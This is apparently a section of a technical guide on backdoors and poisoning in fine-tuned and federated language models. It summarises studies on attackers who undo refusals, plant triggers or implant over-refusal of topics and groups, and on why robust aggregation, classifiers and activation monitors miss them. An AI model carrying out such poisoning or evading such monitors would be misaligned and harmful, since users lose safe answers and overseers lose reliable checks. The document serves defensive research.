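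The same factor also slows learning of the ordinary task, so a low rank helps only if that task needs fewer new directions than the backdoor does. A higher learning rate could offset some of the difference in both cases. Learning rates have already complicated the comparison of adapter ranks in research on subliminal learning, and could do so here. The theory also assumes extremely wide networks in which only one layer differs between the two methods.

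Low rank also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues found that adapters resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning but are more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning. Low-rank adapters can also strengthen subliminal learning and emergent misalignment. They do not protect against a backdoor already in the source model, whose weights they leave frozen. Zhao Shuai, who led the NTU study, told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general-purpose defence "remains limited in practice". The NTU researchers designed the defence for correctly labelled poison, and its effect on mislabelled data needs further study.

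### Keeping a model's refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals because nothing in the data reinforces them. The simplest remedy is to mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. In the earlier illustration, a model refuses when 3h − b is positive, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and b is the model's readiness to answer. Once helpful examples push b above 3, the model answers harmful requests too. Safety examples can raise the weight on h at the same time. If b reaches 4 but the weight on h reaches 5, the model refuses harmful requests (5 − 4 = 1) and still answers harmless ones (0 − 4 = −4).

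Users can add safety examples to their fine-tuning data. They don't need access to the weights, so this also works through an online service. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples made fine-tuned Llama models considerably safer, but that too many made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Other methods restrict which changes fine-tuning can make. Qi's 2024 paper on shallow safety training proposes limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. Safe LoRA, also from 2024, uses the difference between the model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which safety training changed them. For each layer, it compares the adapter's change with the part of that change that lies along those directions. If the two differ too much, it keeps only that part.

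Suppose safety training moved a layer's two weights along (1, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0.3, 0.4). The part of this change along the safety direction is (0.3, 0), and the cosine of the angle between the full change and that part is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA would replace the change with (0.3, 0), discarding whatever the new task had stored in the second weight. But a change of (−0.3, 0), which partly reverses the safety training, has a cosine of 1 and would pass, because the comparison doesn't distinguish between moving forward and backward along the safety direction.

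A user can also repair the model afterwards by adding back some of the original safety training:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + λ · V

In the refusal example, suppose safety training raised the weight on h from 0 to 3 and lowered b from 2 to 1, so V is (3, −1). Fine-tuning left the weights at (3, 4). With λ = 0.5, they become (4.5, 3.5), so harmful requests score 1 and the model refuses them again. With λ = 5, b falls to −1 and the model also refuses harmless requests. The user therefore has to test both refusals and performance on the new task before choosing λ.

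Another option is brief retraining on correct examples, which reversed most emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments.

### What tests can rule out

Testing a model only on its target task can miss the faults described in earlier sections, which often appeared outside that task. Useful tests therefore also include harmful requests, unrelated questions and prompts in several languages, all run with the finished product's system prompt. Running the same tests on the source model helps the user tell inherited faults from new ones.

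Passing these tests limits only how often the model fails on similar inputs. If it fails on a share p of them, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one ordinary input in a thousand, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary inputs all miss it is about 5%, so 3,000 clean results are good evidence against such a fault. They are no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary inputs, because none of those tests would activate it. Guessing the trigger isn't practical either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings.

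Many backdoors don't require the exact trigger, as this calculation assumes they do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor in one small model about half the time, so trying each token would probably expose that backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

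Attackers can choose triggers that a tester would be unlikely to find by trying random words. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers in different parts of a prompt, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. Looking inside the model while it runs may not help either. In the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined, adding the trigger made the internal representations of harmful requests look like those of harmless ones, so a monitor trained to recognise harmful requests from these representations could miss them.

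Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's behaviour after release. Users can also limit the damage from a hidden backdoor by restricting what the model can access. For example, a coding agent that can't read a password file can't upload it, whatever comment an attacker leaves in the code.

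## What happens to a language model's safety training when many parties fine-tune it together?

In federated instruction tuning, several parties train one language model to follow instructions without showing each other their conversations. Each party keeps an identical frozen copy of the source model and trains an adapter on its own requests and replies, for example from a customer service desk. It sends the adapter to a server, which averages the adapters it receives and returns the result for the next round.

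Averaging adapters isn't quite the same as averaging models. An adapter changes a layer by the product of two matrices, B and A, and the server usually averages each matrix separately. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and one participant returns B = 1 and A = 2 while another returns B = 3 and A = 4. Their changes to the layer are 2 and 12, which average 7, but the averaged adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, which changes the layer by 6.

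The requests a shared model refuses depend on whose replies it learns from, and harmful replies spread to it as easily as safe ones. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, had ten participants fine-tune Llama2-7B on 500 examples each. When about 15 of each participant's examples were safety examples, the shared model scored 95 out of 100 on a safety test, compared with 38.5 without them.

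### How a few participants can undo refusals

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) reported what they describe as the first demonstration of such an attack. Ten participants, three of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama2-7B over 100 rounds, and the server picked three of the ten at random for each round. The honest participants trained on real conversations between people and chatbots from the LMSYS-Chat and WildChat collections. The attackers followed the protocol but trained on harmful requests with harmful answers, either from BeaverTails, a public collection for safety research, or from a synthetic set.

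The researchers then gave the shared model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They used MD-Judge, a language model that assesses safety, to measure the percentage of answers that were safe. The last column shows this percentage after the server fine-tuned the attacked model on safety examples written by another language model.

| Honest data | Attackers' data | No attack | Attack, plain average | Attack, best of six robust rules | Attack, then repair |
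|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 84.2 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 82.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Synthetic | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| WildChat | Synthetic | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |

According to the abstract, the attack cuts safety by 70%, existing defences recover at most 4 points, and the repair recovers up to 69. The tables don't quite match these figures. The largest fall in safety is 54.8 points, and the relative falls range from 61% to 87%. Existing defences recovered up to 5.4 points here and 5.8 in a test with 100 participants. The repair recovered up to 71.7 points here and 80.4 in a test that included programming data. In both the abstract and the tables, the attack greatly reduces safety, and the repair can restore far more of it than existing defences can.

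This version of Llama2-7B had no safety training, so the honest participants' data was its only source for learning to refuse. The attack therefore kept the model from learning to refuse, rather than removing refusals that a developer had already trained.

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested the second case with four safety-trained chat models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Before fine-tuning, all four gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Fifteen participants then trained them on medical exam questions or mathematics problems, all taking part in every round. When one or five of the 15 were attackers, the share of harmful answers passed 70% by round 20 in most tests with LoRA adapters. With two methods that train far fewer weights than LoRA, the share typically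 ended between 40% and 60%, but those methods didn't reliably make the models better at medicine.

The damage persisted after the attackers left. In a shorter run, three attackers left after round 5, when the share of harmful answers had reached as much as 57% on one test and 65% on another. Several more rounds of honest training on medical data hardly changed it. Honest training often gradually removes a backdoor, but here the medical data didn't train the model to refuse again.

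One attacker in 15 is a single hospital in a small federation, but the same share of a billion phones is about 67 million.

### Why robust averaging misses harmful updates

Ye and colleagues argue that harmful and helpful examples teach a model nearly the same thing, which is to answer directly and in detail instead of refusing. The two kinds of example therefore produce similar updates.

In the earlier illustration, a model refuses when 3h − b is positive. Training on a helpful answer to a harmless request raises b, the readiness to answer. Training on a harmful answer also raises b, but it lowers the weight on h, which marks harmful requests. With a third weight that matters only for the subject a participant deals with, three updates might look like this:

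| Participant | Change in weight on h | Change in b | Change in subject weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, cookery | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Honest, law | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Attacker | −1 | +1 | +3 |

The attacker's update is 1 away from the cookery participant's, while the two honest updates are 6 apart. A rule that compares whole updates, as Krum does, would reject the law participant's update. Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they mixed five sources of data in one federation. They did not see honest and malicious updates form separate groups, and Krum gave no weight to two honest participants.

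Their main tests also put these rules at an unusual disadvantage. Krum can't allow for any attackers when it receives only three updates per round. And when the server picks three participants out of ten, three of whom are malicious, attackers outnumber honest participants in about 18% of rounds, where no majority rule can help.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by including all 15 participants in every round, three of them malicious. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini and measured the percentage of AdvBench requests that it answered harmfully. ClippedClustering, one of the rules they tested, caps the size of updates and then averages the largest group of similar ones.

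| Rule | Honest data all medical | Honest data all mathematics | Half medical, half mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

Harmful updates are not always hard to detect. When the honest participants all worked on the same subject, ClippedClustering stopped the attack almost completely. When they worked on two subjects, every aggregation rule failed, a known problem when participants' data differ. DnC also failed on mathematics alone and did much worse than plain averaging, perhaps because it removed honest updates instead of the attackers'.

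### A classifier for adapter updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, argue that a server can tell harmful updates from helpful ones if it knows what to look for. Before the federation starts, they simulate participants, label each simulated update as honest or malicious, and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier gives an update the score

s = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the change in the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer, scaled to length 1. The classifier learns a and c, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.8 counts as malicious.

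In the three-participant example, the classifier could base its score on the weight on h alone, without using the subject weight. With a = (−20, 0, 0) and c = −3, the attacker scores 0.95 and both honest participants score 0.05. Krum can't favour one weight like this because it has no examples to learn from about which differences matter.

The server turns the scores into a trust value wᵢ for each participant and uses it in the average:

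participant's share = nᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ

If three participants have equal amounts of data and trust values of 1, 1 and 0.1, the third participant's share falls from 33% to about 5%. If the average trust in a round is below 0.2, the server discards the round.

Tao and colleagues test three ways of obtaining the trust value. The client-level version scores the update each participant submits. The step-level version scores the adapter after each of ten local training steps. In the shadow-level version, each participant also trains a second adapter that is used only for detection and never enters the average.

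Their federation closely follows Ye and colleagues' design, with newer source models. On Llama 3.1 8B, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data, the MD-Judge safety score fell from 75.8 to 20.8 when 20% of participants were malicious. The next table gives scores with 30% malicious and BeaverTails as the attackers' data:

| Rule | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
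|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 75.8 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Plain average | 14.8 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 6.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Step-level | 76.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Client-level | 66.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 75.8 |
| Shadow-level | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

The Llama results are strong evidence that the two kinds of update differ consistently. The Qwen results also weaken Ye and colleagues' claim, because DnC recovered more than 20 points in both columns without labelled examples. How well a general rule can separate the updates seems to depend on the source model.

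Only the shadow-level version restored safety in all four columns, and it depends on the attacker's cooperation. Each participant runs the second adapter itself, so a dishonest participant could train that adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. The step-level version has a similar weakness, because only the participant sees its own intermediate steps. The client-level version needs only the submitted update. It worked well on Llama, but on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat it did worse than DnC and left the safety score almost 40 points below normal.

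Tao and colleagues also tested the classifier under favourable conditions. The labelled attacks it trained on came from the same collections as the attacks it had to detect, although they removed overlapping examples. Every participant's adapter had to start from the same random values as the adapters used to train the classifier, and a classifier trained for one source model may not work for another. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the classifier. Such an attacker might confine harmful changes to layers that the classifier doesn't examine.

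Another weakness is that the step-level and client-level versions stop updating trust values after 20 of the 100 rounds, because the classifier became less accurate as the shared model changed. A participant that behaved well for 20 rounds would then keep its good rating for the other 80, however it behaved. This loss of accuracy would matter even more in a federation that keeps taking on new tasks, the setting that *Safe-FCL* (2026) addresses.

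Some honest participants also lose influence. On Llama, the client-level version caught every malicious update but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 17% of honest ones, depending on the setting. Usefulness mostly stayed the same, except with the step-level version on WildChat and BeaverTails, which scored 3.02 on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, compared with 3.95 for the attacked model without a defence.

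### Repairing the shared model afterwards

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server fine-tunes the shared adapter after the last round, without changing the updates themselves. It trains for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The server can do this without identifying the attackers or their method.

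The safety score depended heavily on where the examples came from. In the four main settings, it ranged from 72.5 to 84.2 when a separate language model wrote them, from 57.7 to 72.9 when the attacked model wrote its own, and from 13.3 to 44.2 when they came from an existing collection.

Most of these repaired models were safer than models that had never been attacked, so the repair did more than undo the attack's damage. When Ye and colleagues applied the same repair to an unattacked model trained on WildChat, its score rose from 43.3 to 74.6. Much of the benefit therefore comes from safety training that the federation had lacked from the start.

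In the four main settings with plain averaging, the repair lowered MT-Bench scores by at most about 6% when another model wrote the examples. The same repair lowered the unattacked WildChat model's score by about 11%, from 4.75 to 4.24. When the attacked model wrote its own examples, the largest drop was about 10%, from 4.14 to 3.73.

Li and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy. They ended one run with a few rounds in which only participants with safety data took part, and the share of harmful answers fell below 10%. But Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 3 points of accuracy on medical questions and about 20 points on mathematics. In their abstract, they write that the repair significantly sacrifices accuracy on the target task. That overstates the result for this model, whose target task was medicine, but the loss in mathematics still matters to anyone who uses the model for more than one purpose.

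### Teaching a model to refuse too much

Attackers can also exploit refusals. Al Mamun and colleagues trained models to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group, and to answer everything else normally. The targets they tested were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

All ten members of the federation took part in each of 30 rounds. One attacker who only poisoned its data made the shared model refuse 58.8% of questions about the target, on average across the four. An attacker who also changed its training objective raised this to 66.3%. In both cases, the model refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics.

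With two attackers, the model refused 95–98% of questions about the Democratic Party. Al Mamun and colleagues then tried four defences, including Multi-Krum and a method that compares each update's direction with the previous round's combined update, but the refusal rate stayed between 91% and 97%. Ten updates are enough for Multi-Krum to allow for two attackers, so small rounds can't explain its failure here.

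Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the attack. Without a defence, the attacked model still scored at least 90 for safety, and its usefulness score barely changed.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that refusals are easy to plant because a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse. They measure the smallest change in the model's output that would raise the probability of an answer from p to α:

D = α · ln(α / p) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

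If a model refuses a question 5% of the time, raising this to 90% requires a change of about 2.4 in its output. If it gives a certain harmful answer 0.1% of the time, raising that to 90% requires a change of about 5.9. Teaching a specific new style of answer requires a further change. The argument depends on refusal being at least as likely as the new answer initially, a condition the theorem wrongly omits in one case. The argument also concerns changes in the model's output, which don't translate directly into changes in its weights.

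Their measurements are better evidence. In a federation protected by Multi-Krum, updates that taught refusals were closer to the previous shared model than both honest updates and updates that taught harmful answers. A rule that excludes outliers would therefore be unlikely to exclude an attacker who plants refusals.

Al Mamun and colleagues also report that existing defences stopped triggered attacks meant to make the shared model answer harmful requests. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, but differences in set-up could explain it. In Al Mamun and colleagues' experiments, all ten participants joined every round, the honest data came from one collection, and the attacks used triggers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that attackers stand out more when honest participants' data are similar.

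Planted refusals can survive when someone adapts the model. In tests without a federation, Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned adapter on 1,000 examples about cricket, and after 150 passes through them the model still refused 19–27% of questions about the four targets. A medical chatbot they built on a model whose training data was 1% poisoned refused 23% of questions from patients listed as South Asian. In a similar test, a tool for screening job applicants rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates, compared with 2% when the same CVs named other universities.

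### Toxic data that nobody planted

Participants can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, because their training data may include insults and threats from private messages or vulnerable code from a developer's files. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a federation trains on such material.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it minimises

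loss = −log σ(β · m)

m = log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of m. At the start of training m is 0, so a reversed pair produces an update of the same size as the correct pair would, but in the opposite direction.

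Ten participants trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on about 16,000 examples, with two of them taking part in each of 100 rounds. When 40% of the examples were harmful, the share of AdvBench requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. But on ready-made prompts designed to get around refusals, the poisoned model complied slightly less often than the original (78.5% versus 83.6%).

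Zhu and colleagues' defence filters the data before training. Each device runs a classifier with 25 million parameters, which imitates a safety model more than 300 times its size. When the classifier flags a request, the device marks a standard refusal as the preferred answer and the original reply as the rejected one. This reduced the share of harmful answers to 14.0%. Discarding flagged examples instead left it at 25.6%, either because the classifier missed some harmful examples or because the remaining data contained too few refusals.

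The filtered model answered 94.4% of harmless requests, about the same as the original model's 92.8%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 59.1%, one point below a model trained only on clean data. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored 38.9%, compared with 45.8% after clean training. The claim that the method doesn't compromise usefulness is therefore too strong.

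The experiment also gives little evidence of how often accidental harm occurs. Some of the harmful data consisted of preference pairs with the labels reversed, which looks more like sabotage than data from a user's phone. The 40% share is an assumption, and real participants may have far less harmful data.

In federated preference training, a reversed preference pair may reflect honest disagreement rather than poisoning. For example, a clinic may prefer a precise answer to a question about drug doses, while a school prefers a refusal. A server that removes either one's updates as poison in effect decides the disagreement in favour of the other. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) describes distinguishing poisoning from such disagreement as an open problem, and notes that there is very little research on federated preference training.

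### Where to put the defence

Filtering data, filtering updates and repairing the model require trust in different parties:

| Defence | Whom the federation must trust | Works with secure aggregation | Reported loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data on devices (FedDetox) | Every participant, to run the filter | Yes | 7 points on TruthfulQA and 1 on MMLU, compared with clean training |
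| Filtering updates (Safe-FedLLM) | The server, which sees every update, and participants too in two of the versions | Not in its present form | Usually small, but about a quarter of the MT-Bench score in one case |
| Repairing the shared model | The server, to choose good safety examples | Yes | Up to 11% on MT-Bench in one study, and up to 3 points in medicine and 20 in mathematics in another |

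A filter on the device suits honest participants with messy data, but an attacker would switch it off. Participants couldn't skip the filter if it ran inside sealed server hardware, as in Google's newer keyboard system. It could still make serious mistakes. If it wrongly flags questions about sexual health, every device will train the model to refuse them, which is the same harm that attackers in Al Mamun and colleagues' paper caused on purpose.

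Secure aggregation rules out the ordinary use of Safe-FedLLM, because the server would see only the sum of the adapters. In principle, participants could prove that their hidden updates pass the client-level test, since it applies a fixed formula to each update separately. EIFFeL, described earlier, supports tests of this kind but requires a lot of computation. Participants would also need to know the formula, so attackers among them could train their updates to pass.

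Repair needs only the finished model, so it fits secure aggregation best and works on both deliberate and accidental damage. Ye and colleagues apply it once, after the last round. Until then, every participant receives the unrepaired model. If training never ends, the server would have to repeat the repair regularly. Al Mamun and colleagues also doubt that a server with no access to participants' data can repair a model without making it forget what it learned from that data.

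More safety examples wouldn't remove planted refusals, since those examples teach the model to refuse. The server could find planted refusals by asking the model the same harmless question about many groups and comparing how often it answers. The server could then fine-tune the model on good answers to the questions the model wrongly refused, provided that the tests included the group the attacker had chosen.
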